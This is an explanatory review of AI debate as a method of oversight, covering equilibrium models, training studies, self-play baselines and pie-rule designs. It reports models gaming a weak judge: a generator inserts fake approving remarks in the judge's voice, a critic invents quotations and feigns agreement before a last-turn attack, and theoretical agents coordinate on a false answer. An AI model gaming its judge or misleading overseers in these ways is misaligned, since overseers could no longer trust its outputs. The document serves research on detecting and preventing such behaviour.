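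Jiang and colleagues went further and let both models change their answers. Two models began with different answers to expert-level questions. Judges were right 49.2% of the time when each model had to defend its answer to the end, and 62.1% of the time when either could adopt the other's answer. In the second setup, the models were also told to find the truth together and to identify the exact point on which they disagreed, so the freedom to switch wasn't the only difference. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow those instructions honestly. If both settle on a wrong answer, a judge who trusts their agreement will accept it.

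### When agreement ends the contest

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, analyses what self-interested agents would do if they could avoid a debate by agreeing. Every agent knows which of two answers is true, and the human doesn't. The agents commit to answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. If all the answers match, the human must accept that answer, and a random draw decides which agent wins. If they differ, a debate follows. In each round, every agent presents a piece of evidence for its answer. Each piece adds 1 to the answer's score if the answer is false and 1 + λ if it is true. The human picks the answer with the higher score, after allowing for any initial leaning, and draws the winner from the agents that gave it.

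The agents mainly want to win, but they also care slightly whether the human is right. A small number ε measures how much, and it is negative if they would rather the human were wrong.

Suppose the truth is slightly easier to support (λ > 0) and two agents would both slightly prefer the human to be wrong (ε < 0). If they disagree, the truthful agent wins, provided the debate is long enough to overcome the human's initial leaning. The second agent therefore does best by telling the truth, whatever the first has said. The first would lose by lying, so it also tells the truth, and the result is the same whichever agent commits first.

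With three agents, two liars can outweigh one truthful agent. Suppose the first agent tells the truth and the second lies. The third then decides which side has the majority. It has the same chance of winning either way, so it lies because it slightly prefers to mislead the human. The second agent can foresee this, and it lies because that gives it a one-half chance of winning, against one third if all three tell the truth. An honest first agent would therefore be outnumbered and lose, so it lies too, and all three give the false answer without any debate.

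If the three committed simultaneously, all telling the truth would also be an equilibrium, because an agent that lied alone would lose. Committing in turn removes that equilibrium. Sornwanee proves that the pattern holds for larger groups when λ and ε are small enough, with all agents telling the truth if their number is even and lying if it is odd.

The pattern reverses if the false answer is easier to support and the agents slightly prefer the human to be right. Both agents then give the false answer, because if only one told the truth, it would lose the debate. This is the simplest case of the main danger of open choice, which is that even well-meaning models pick whatever will persuade the judge.

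The model is a poor guide to how many debaters to use, because its evidence only adds up and nobody can rebut it. Rebuttal is the main reason to expect debate to expose lies. The model does give a reason not to treat agreement between AI models as proof, particularly when they can see each other's answers before committing to their own.

### Practice in arguing for falsehoods

Assigning sides gives the overseer balanced data, but doing so in training rewards a model for defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues cite two experiments that trained debaters this way, by Radhakrishnan in 2023 and by Arnesen and colleagues in 2024. In both, debaters had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer.

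Assigning sides conflicts with one of the main hopes for debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that debate training has made a model honest. The argument relies on the equilibrium that the 2018 proposal hoped for, in which both debaters do best by answering honestly. A debater assigned a wrong answer can't win honestly, so a game that assigns sides can't have this equilibrium.

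It is unknown whether training debaters to argue assigned sides makes them less honest outside debates. No published experiment appears to have compared their honesty there with that of debaters trained to choose their own side.

Research on other kinds of training gives some reason to worry. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), models became dishonest in other situations when as little as 1% of their training examples were flawed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same pattern with 1% to 5% flawed examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in a narrow field led to broadly harmful behaviour, while training it on correct advice did not. When the two were mixed, the effect depended on the share of incorrect data.

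If sides were assigned, half of a debater's training examples would be arguments for wrong answers, far more than 5%. But the models in those studies learned to give bad answers as if they were sincere, while a debater is told to defend a side and has an opponent to contradict it. The debater may learn to argue this way only in debates.

The damage may also be limited or reversible. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that one model trained on insecure code went back to normal after training on about 200 harmless examples. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that training a model to lie may teach it only a simple habit of lying, not a general strategy of deception, and that showing that it had learned anything broader would take careful analysis.

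The worry applies to training but not to testing, because running a model through debates with assigned sides doesn't change the model. An overseer can therefore measure how a judge copes with wrong answers without teaching the debater to defend them. A judge in training also needs to hear arguments for wrong answers, but a separate model that nobody plans to deploy could write those arguments.

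## Does training one model in both roles keep a debate balanced?

Self-play keeps one debater from outgrowing the other, because a single model plays both roles and every update to its weights changes both players. The prompt determines which role it plays. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. At three points in training, the model won 51% to 52% of games against a copy of itself from 16 training steps earlier.

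Self-play prevents one debater from being more skilled than the other, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having the better role. Two equally good but fallible tic-tac-toe players will each do better when they move first. The model may also be better at one role than the other, for example at finding faults than at solving problems. Training may even increase the role advantage, if the model learns to exploit a role that it first played clumsily.

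*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), an early success in training debaters, largely avoided this problem by giving both debaters the same task. They debated questions about short stories that the judge could not read. One copy of a small model, Llama 3 8B, defended the correct answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one, so the model argued for a wrong answer half the time. The debaters wrote simultaneously and the judge read their arguments in random order, so neither had the last word. Because some answers were still easier to defend than others, the researchers ran each debate twice, with the sides swapped, when they compared versions of the model.

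The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during debate training, while training a lone consultant brought no such gain. The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. Across all versions of the model, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading speeches for both answers by consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. If replies have little effect on the judge, a better chance to reply gives a debater little advantage, but this may not hold for a critic, whose only role is to reply.

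### A generator and a critic with the same weights

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of debate training in which Alice solved mathematics problems, Bob attacked her solutions, and the judge's votes gave Alice a reward of r and Bob a reward of 1 − r. One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice and Bob. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not updated during training.

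The problems resembled those in the AIME, an American competition for strong high school math students. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was then grading a model that was better than it at these problems. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

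For each problem, the training program randomly picked either Alice's turn or Bob's, so roughly half of each batch trained the model as Alice and half as Bob. If it picked Bob's turn, the model wrote one solution as Alice and several critiques of it as Bob, and learned only from the critiques. If it picked Alice's, the model wrote several solutions as Alice and one critique of each as Bob, and learned only from the solutions. Both players could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they presented.

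Kenton and colleagues compared this with training Alice alone, using either the same judge's votes or a checker that had the correct answers. On problems not used in training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the checker. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training with the checker.

The two-point gain is small, and it comes from four debate runs and three runs with the judge alone. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

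The two methods differed more after the peak. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with debate her accuracy levelled off near its highest point. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there, so the two-point difference at the peak understates the value of a method that keeps accuracy from falling.

Accuracy held up because the judge stayed reliable. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. With TP and TN for correct solutions accepted and wrong ones rejected, and FP and FN for wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected, it is

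MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

In an invented example, Alice solves 75 of 100 problems correctly. The judge accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 5 of the 25 wrong ones, so Alice wins 75% of the time and the coefficient is 0.73. After more training, Alice is more persuasive but no better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 73 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones. Her win rate rises to 93%, and the coefficient falls to 0.29.

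When Alice trained alone, she began to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who was not part of that version. In one transcript, she gave a wrong answer to a counting puzzle and added imaginary remarks in which Bob could find no flaw and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge accepted the answer. About 90% of her solutions contained these impersonations when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

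Alice didn't develop these habits in debate, and the judge's reliability stayed steady for much longer. Some of Bob's critiques worked as the designers hoped. In one debate, Alice found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. Bob explained in under 100 words that no valid numbers would put it there, and the judge rejected the solution.

### The critic's advantage

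These results depended on word limits that handicapped Bob. In preliminary runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was swayed by length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the study. They attribute Bob's advantage to seeing Alice's solution before he writes. He can adapt his attack to her solution, while she has to write one that will withstand any attack he might make.

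A critic who always wins is no use to an overseer, even if the training procedure is fair to the model as a whole. If Alice loses whether her solution is right or wrong, her reward carries almost no information about whether it is correct. Self-play did not prevent this and may have contributed to it, since half of the training went into making the model better at playing Bob.

To fix this, the experimenters limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and Bob lost reward in proportion to how far he exceeded it. Alice's first solution had no such limit. The experimenters chose the limits themselves, though a pie rule could in principle let one player propose a limit and the other pick a role. Training and peak accuracy were similar at all three limits. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated,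 but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

A word limit restrains honest critics as well as dishonest ones. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker judge, and if Bob can't explain them, Alice can get away with them. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a real drawback, but they think debate training will probably produce debaters who hack the judge by default unless something restrains the players.

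Telling Bob to be honest didn't restrain him. Most of the debate runs used a prompt that called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved just like a Bob prompted to provide the strongest evidence against Alice, because his reward was 1 − r under either prompt. Besides pointing out skipped steps, he quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

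Rewards also overrode a prompt that told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. Bob had to attack correct solutions as well as wrong ones, so he could not win every debate honestly.

A further experiment suggests that Bob's shortcomings came partly from trouble convincing this judge, not just from a lack of mathematical ability. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained only the critic, using the known answers. The critic learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

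At about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on easier mathematics problems, again with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, accuracy rose but reward hacking worsened. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic would first agree that the solution seemed correct, then denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

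The proposer's accuracy still kept rising. This can happen because the proposer learns from the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the proposer loses most debates but still receives more reward on average for being correct. The judge's verdicts, however, would be a poor guide to whether a particular solution was correct.

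Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models' starting points partly explain the difference between the two studies. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of their problems, so they restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The two studies also used different models and data, so a direct comparison would have to change one thing at a time. In their 2026 paper on human and model judges, Carro and colleagues cite both studies and describe preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

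### Giving the generator the last word

A designer can let the generator reply to the critic instead of restricting the critic. With the standard judge and a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal by Alice made no difference, apparently because the judge was already performing well enough without it. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself.

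Under these conditions, the judge stayed most reliable when Alice could reply, less reliable when the debate ended with the critique, and least reliable when it read only her solution. Validation accuracy followed the same order. When Alice could reply, the model trained under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of the two-turn debate under the standard judge.

In the two-turn debates, Bob relied mainly on bluffs that the weak judge needed help to detect. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question. A rebuttal lets Alice point out that a quotation is invented. In one debate, Bob vaguely urged the judge to examine Alice's calculus. She explained why the step was standard, and the judge correctly accepted her solution.

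A rebuttal also gives Alice the last word instead of Bob, and she used it as he had, with capital letters and accusations. The improvement could come from the content of her replies or just from her speaking last. If the judge favoured the last speaker regardless of content, it should have accepted more wrong solutions as well as more correct ones, which would not in itself make it more reliable. The higher reliability is therefore some evidence that her replies contained useful information. Debates that ended with another turn for Bob would be a better test.

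### Does the critic have to learn?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob, the critic, has to train alongside Alice. In preliminary experiments, they tried using fixed models as critics, which a designer might prefer if training makes the critic better at misleading the judge. They also tried allowing draws. Both variants did about as well as training with the judge alone, or worse.

They also tried to help the judge without a critic. In one version, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than one who saw a single solution at a time. In another, Alice had to write in short numbered steps. This lowered her peak accuracy, and the decline that followed was sharper.

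Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment reached a different conclusion about the critic in a 2026 study that imitated training without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model estimated how likely each solution was to be correct after reading a critique. The team then applied best-of-N selection, which draws N items from the pool and keeps the one that scores highest for its player. With N = 10, the top solution in a pool of 50 has a 1 − (49/50)¹⁰ ≈ 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random pick.

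This method lets an experimenter strengthen one player and leave the other alone, which is hard when both share weights. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate and lowered their accuracy, much as happened to Alice when she trained without Bob. Adding an ordinary critique to each solution prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal mathematical proofs. A rebuttal round helped with the programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt with the proofs.

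The null result comes from only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment cautions that sampling noise could hide a small benefit from a stronger critic. The critic also had no private reasoning, so it sometimes raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which may have made the judge distrust it.

The disagreement could arise because selection picks the best of what a model already writes, one question at a time, while a model in training can discover a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. After cutting their training set to a fifth of its size, Kenton and colleagues concluded that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at solving mathematics. A fixed critic may be good enough against a generator that has not found such a trick, but fail against one that has had thousands of attempts to find what the critic misses.

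Testing debate only before training could also lead a developer to abandon a method that would later work. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was already better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues' model began slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems, but the benefit of debate appeared as training went on.

### A separate average for each role

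Self-play has a further difficulty when one role wins more often than the other. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what earned a high reward, and usually judges whether a reward is high by comparing it with an average, called a baseline. If a single average covers both roles and the generator usually wins, the generator will seem to be doing well even when it plays badly, and the critic's good play will be undervalued.

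*SPIRAL* gives each role in each game its own average. After a game, the program takes the reward R of one player and updates that role's running average b:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average moves. The program then computes the advantage, A = R − b, and adjusts the model to make what that player wrote more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. It then does the same for the other player, using the other role's average.

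Suppose a generator wins 75% of its debates and a critic wins 25%, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average reward is 0.5 across both roles, 0.75 for the generator alone and 0.25 for the critic alone. Once these averages have settled, the advantages are as follows.

| Result | One shared average | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| Generator wins | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Generator loses | −0.50 | −0.75 |
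| Critic wins | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Critic loses | −0.50 | −0.25 |

With one shared average, the generator's mean advantage is +0.25 and the critic's is −0.25, so the updates tend to encourage whatever the generator wrote and discourage whatever the critic wrote, good or bad. Each effect averages out over a very large number of samples, because a model can't make everything it might write more likely at once. In a batch of realistic size, both effects add noise. With separate averages, both mean advantages are zero and the mean squared advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, which reduces the noise.

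When Liu and colleagues trained without the separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the separate averages, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. *MARSHAL* (2025), another system for training models on games, likewise compares each player only with others in the same role.

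Subtracting the average doesn't change who wins. The generator still wins 75% of the debates, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether it deserved to. Suppose that 75% of its solutions are correct. If a judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, the generator wins 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of the time. Correct solutions then earn 0.15 more than the average and wrong ones 0.45 less, so the generator learns to be right. If a second judge accepts 75% of the correct solutions and 75% of the wrong ones, the win rates and averages are the same, but both kinds of solution earn the average, so training doesn't improve the generator's mathematics.

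An uneven win rate is not necessarily a fault. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who made no mistakes would give the generator 75% of the wins. Adjusting the word limits until each role won half the time would make the judge reject at least a third of the correct solutions. A better target is for correct solutions to win much more often than wrong ones.

Separate averages also don't discourage judge hacking. In the example, the critic gains 0.75 for each win, whether it found a real error or obscured a correct solution with verbiage. Wells and colleagues compared each reward only with others from the same role, and their critic still learned to mislead the judge.

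If one role wins every time, the method stops working. A critic that always wins has an average of 1 and a generator that always loses has an average of 0, so every advantage is zero and neither role learns. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stagnation in language games such as bargaining, where self-play drifted towards a single predictable outcome. Its remedy changes the baseline when results become one-sided, so that the usual outcome earns less and a rare one earns more. In a negotiation game, the smaller of the two models trained had an average win rate of 32% against outside opponents with this remedy, compared with 17% with *SPIRAL*'s method.

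A rare win in those games is a real achievement because the rules determine who won, but a rare win in a debate may be a mistake by a fallible judge. If the generator almost always wins because its solutions are almost always correct, a bonus for unusual outcomes would reward the critic most for the few times it persuaded the judge to reject a correct one.

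## Could one debater set the terms and the other choose the role?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of the pie rule or cut-and-choose with AI debaters. The arguments for and against these methods rely on theory and on experiments with related tasks, such as models betting on their own chances of winning.

### Cutting the answers

Suppose one debater, the cutter, proposes two answers to a question, and the other picks which one to defend. Let p be the probability that the judge will choose the first answer after the debate. The chooser defends whichever answer is more likely to win, so it wins with probability max(p, 1 − p), and the cutter wins with probability

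1 − max(p, 1 − p).

If the cutter proposes a correct answer and a weak wrong one, so that p = 0.9, it wins 10% of the time. Its win rate is highest, at 50%, when p = 1/2, so the cutter looks for two answers that the judge can't tell apart.

It could find them by wording the same answer in two ways, by pairing the truth with a falsehood that this judge finds equally convincing, or by proposing two wrong answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes a simplified debate game in which the debaters also propose their own answers, and it defines the debate error as the distance between the winning answer and the true one. If the true answer is 100 and a cutter proposes 90 and 110, the error is 10 whichever answer wins.

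An overseer who could make the cutter include the correct answer would already know that answer. Even if the cutter did include it, at p = 1/2 the judge would pick it only half the time. The chooser's decision wouldn't help either. A model's free choice of side gives some evidence about which answer is easier to defend, but a chooser facing two equally good sides has no reason to prefer the true one.

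The same incentive could help test a judge on questions with known answers. If the experimenter supplies the correct answer and the cutter supplies the wrong one, the cutter does best by finding a wrong answer that this judge can't distinguish from the correct one. A collection of such pairs would show where the judge is weak.

### Cutting the terms

The cutter could instead set a rule of the debate, such as the critic's word limit, which the experimenters chose in the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues. Before seeing the problem, the other player would then choose whether to be the generator or the critic.

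Suppose 75% of the generator's solutions are correct, which is about the peak accuracy in that study. If the terms let the judge decide every case correctly, the chooser would take the generator's role and win 75% of the time, leaving the cutter to win 25% as the critic. The cutter therefore does better with terms that make the two roles equally attractive.

Let a be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones. The roles are equal when

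0.75a + 0.25b = 0.5.

If the judge accepts no wrong solutions (b = 0), then a = 2/3, so it rejects a third of the correct ones. If it accepts some wrong solutions, a must be smaller, so with equal roles the judge always rejects at least a third of the correct solutions. When b = 0, the judge is right 75% of the time, the same as if it accepted every solution.

The damage grows as the generator improves. If a share q of solutions is correct, with q above one half, the roles can be equal only if the judge rejects at least 1 − 1/(2q) of the correct ones. That is 44% when 90% of solutions are correct, and 50% when all of them are.

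A cutter could probably reach this point by adjusting the word limit. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, which had no limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. To make the roles equal, the cutter would raise the limit until the critic's verbosity made up for the shortage of real errors.

An overseer can avoid this by choosing terms based on how accurate they make the judge's verdicts. In this invented example, 75% of solutions are again correct.

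| Critic's word limit | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Generator wins | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 96% | 60% | 87% | 82% |
| Medium | 92% | 20% | 74% | 89% |
| Long | 60% | 20% | 50% | 65% |

The pie rule would lead to the long limit, which is fair to both roles but under which the judge is least accurate. An overseer who compared accuracy would choose the medium limit. The comparison requires questions with known answers, and the overseer would have to repeat it as training changed the critic. The best limit for mathematics problems also might not suit a task whose answers nobody can check.

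### Paying the weaker role

If the roles have to be equally attractive, a fixed transfer of reward can make them so without changing any verdicts. In the example with a perfect judge, the generator expects a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the generator gives the critic 0.25 in every debate, win or lose, both expect 0.5, and the judge can still accept every correct solution.

The pie rule can set the payment too. One player names an amount t, and the other chooses a role. If the cutter thinks it would earn g as generator and c as critic, the roles are equal to it when g − t = c + t, so it names

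t = (g − c)/2.

With g = 0.75 and c = 0.25, that is 0.25. Go players can settle *komi*, the second player's bonus points, in a similar way, but *komi* counts towards the score and can change who wins. A bonus added to the critic's side of the judge's verdict would also affect the result and lead the judge to reject correct solutions, so the payment has to come after the verdict.

A fixed payment also does not change either player's incentive to play well. With the payment, a generator gets 0.75 for a win and −0.25 for a loss, so winning is still worth 1 more than losing. Kenton and colleagues similarly note that their rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, which does not affect the equilibria.

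The same holds in training. *GameSmith* (2026), a system that trains a language model against a copy of itself on computer-generated games, subtracts from each reward the average result for that player's seat and an estimate of how good its position was. Neither amount depends on the move the model then makes, so neither biases the training. To see why, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and let ∇ stand for the change as its weights change. Adding a constant b to every reward changes the average update by

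Σ b∇π(y) = b∇Σπ(y) = b∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all the possible responses always add up to 1.

Training that keeps a separate average for each role, as Liu and colleagues did in *SPIRAL*, would cancel the payment, because each role's average would shift by the amount paid or received. A payment therefore matters only when a player chooses its role, not when the training program assigns it.

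A payment can't make the judge more accurate. A judge who accepts 75% of solutions at random calls for the same payment, 0.25, as a perfect judge. Letting the cutter set both the word limit and the payment would not help. It could offset the effect of any limit with a suitable payment and expect 0.5, so it would have no reason to prefer a limit that helps the judge. Kenton and colleagues call for ways of balancing debates that restrict the critic less than word limits do, but payments can't replace word limits, because the critic in their debates was misleading the judge and could have done so whatever the payment.

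### Can a model play the cutter?

A cutter has to estimate the odds before the debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debater gave three speeches and, after each one, privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. It placed the first bet before seeing any of the opponent's arguments.

Only one side can win, so debaters' bets on their own chances of winning would average 50% across the two sides if they were accurate, even on a lopsided motion. The first bets averaged 72.9%, and the last averaged 83.3%. By the end, both debaters put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of debates. When models debated copies of themselves and knew the opponent was equally capable, the average bet still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that their chance was exactly 50%, it rose from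 50.0% to 57.1%.

The study can't show which individual bets were too high. Model judges gave the side opposing the motion about 70% of the wins, but they often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their own verdicts when judging the same debate again. The averages don't depend on those verdicts.

A pie rule can still work when the cutter is overconfident, because the payment it names depends on the difference between its estimated chances in the two roles. Suppose the generator's true chance of winning is 75% and the critic's is 25%. A model that overrates its chances by 10 points in both roles would estimate g = 0.85 and c = 0.35, and would still name the correct payment of 0.25. The payment is wrong if the model overrates one role more than the other. If it thinks the generator will win 90% of the time and the critic 10%, it names 0.40. A chooser who knows the true chances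 then plays the critic and expects 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65, which leaves the cutter 0.35.

In self-play, the chooser is a copy of the cutter and probably shares its mistake. It would consider both roles equally good at 0.40, so it would have no reason to exploit the error. The wrong payment could then persist until both copies learned otherwise from experience.

A model could plausibly overrate the generator's role, because models also overrate their ability to do the underlying work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. The models' decisions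 were roughly rational given their estimates. A model playing the cutter might therefore understand the incentive but still name poor terms because it misjudged the odds.

Changing when and how a model is asked for its confidence may improve its estimates. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates. When Prasad and Nguyen's prompt told models to consider why the opponent might win, confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% during a debate. A cutter would set the terms before writing any arguments, and would have to consider both roles anyway.

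Models can judge the balance of simple games quite well. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to predict the likely results of 121 board games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe, from descriptions before anyone had played. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. GPT-5's predictions were close to that estimate 88% of the time, compared with 69% for people, 91% for a program that searched through possible moves, and about 60% for GPT-4. But the rules of a board game settle who wins, whereas a judge decides a debate, so the cutter would have to know the judge's weaknesses to predict the winner.

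Division tasks suggest that some models choose fair terms more readily than they devise them. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide indivisible goods fairly among people whose valuations the prompt listed. Unlike human participants, the models rarely minimised the inequality between recipients. When they could also hand out money, only GPT-4o made much use of it to reduce the inequality. Yet when given a menu of possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal one. An experimenter might therefore get better results by giving a cutter a list of payments to choose from. However, these were 2024 models dividing goods among other people, with nothing to gain for themselves.

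Cut-and-choose also needs a selfish chooser, since the cutter has no reason to divide evenly if the chooser will leave the better piece. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give away. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models tended towards an even split and were more generous than people. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen was more self-interested. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen more generous than people. Training on wins would probably reduce this generosity, as it ended the critic's early habit of conceding in Kenton and colleagues' debates.

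### Rules that treat the sides unequally

The pie rule is meant to make the roles equal, but mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested players, gives reasons to doubt that goal. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, start with a rule that treats the debaters alike but still strongly favours the one with more evidence. In their example, two economists disagree about whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with rising or falling productivity. Each must give a politician four supporting examples, which the politician can verify. One economist has 32 examples and the other has 8, so both can easily supply four.

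The politician can use an arbitrary rule to tell the two economists apart. Suppose the politician announces in advance a random ranking of every set of four examples that either economist might submit, and the higher-ranked set wins. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets and the other can form only 70, so the one with more evidence wins about 99.8% of the time. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether a debate of this general kind has a rule that never picks the wrong side. Their approach depends on a judge who can verify the evidence, and an overseer of a stronger model often can't.

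Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, show that the most accurate rule may favour one role. In their model, five facts bear on a decision, and each supports one of two debaters. A listener wants to side with whichever debater at least three facts support. Both debaters know all five facts and can't lie, but the listener has time to hear only two arguments in total. The facts can fall in 32 ways, and the best rule picks the wrong side in the fewest of them.

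If only one debater speaks and wins by presenting any two favourable facts, the listener makes 10 mistakes, one for each case in which the speaker has exactly two. Requiring both facts to come from the group {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5} reduces this to 4. A speaker with three favourable facts must have two in the same group, but many speakers with only two do not. If the debaters each present one fact simultaneously, the best rule makes 5 mistakes on average. If they speak in turn, the best rule makes 3. One such rule follows.

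| Debater 1 presents fact | Debater 2 wins only by replying with fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

All five facts carry equal weight, but only fact 2 answers fact 1. A debater who replies with fact 3 has in effect admitted that fact 2 supports the other side. Glazer and Rubinstein found that people reason in a similar way. They asked 38 students which city would best counter evidence that education had declined in Bangkok. The options were Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, all with equally good evidence of improvement. Half the students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%.

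Under the rule in the table, debater 1 wins if it presents fact 1 and debater 2 replies with fact 3. Debater 1 also wins if the facts are swapped. An overseer who swapped the arguments to check for position bias would see the first speaker win both times and might blame the judge, even though the most accurate rule produces this pattern.

The rule also gives debater 1 a slight advantage. Two of its three mistakes favour debater 1 and one favours debater 2, so debater 1 wins in 17 of the 32 cases. Glazer and Rubinstein's simultaneous rule gives each debater 16 wins on average, but it makes two more mistakes. No sequential rule with only three mistakes can give each debater 16 wins, because chance never decides the winner and three mistakes can't be split equally. Flipping a coin to decide who speaks first would give both debaters the same chance of winning without adding a mistake.

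Glazer and Rubinstein don't offer this as a general theory of debate, and their best rule would be awkward to use. If the listener can tell only whether a city is in the Far East, the best rule for debaters who speak in turn leads to 7 mistakes, more than letting one debater speak alone.

They also describe a debate that never leads to a mistake, which their main model excludes because debaters can make false claims in it. Debater 1 names three facts that it claims support its side, and debater 2 wins by showing that any one of them does not, so the two roles are as different as those of a generator and a critic. The listener has to check only one fact.

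## What happens when one player names the odds and the other picks the bet?

Cut-and-choose rewards the debater who proposes the answers for hiding the truth, because that debater does best with two answers the judge can't tell apart. The incentive changes if the cutter has to name a probability instead. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used such an arrangement to explain what a person's probability for an event means. One player sets the price of a promise to pay $1 if an event happens, such as a particular candidate winning an election. The opponent then either buys the promise at that price or makes the first player buy it.

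Let p be the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, and q the event's true chance. An opponent who knows q buys the bet when p is too low and sells it when p is too high, gaining |q − p| on average, and the first player loses the same amount. If the first player names 0.7 for an event with a 0.9 chance, they lose 20 cents on average. They avoid an expected loss only by naming p = q.

The player who names the odds is safest making both sides of the bet equally good, just as someone cutting a cake is safest making the pieces equal. This player can adjust only the odds, and the two sides are equally good when the odds match the event's true probability. The player therefore does best by naming accurate odds, and anyone watching learns from them how likely the event is.

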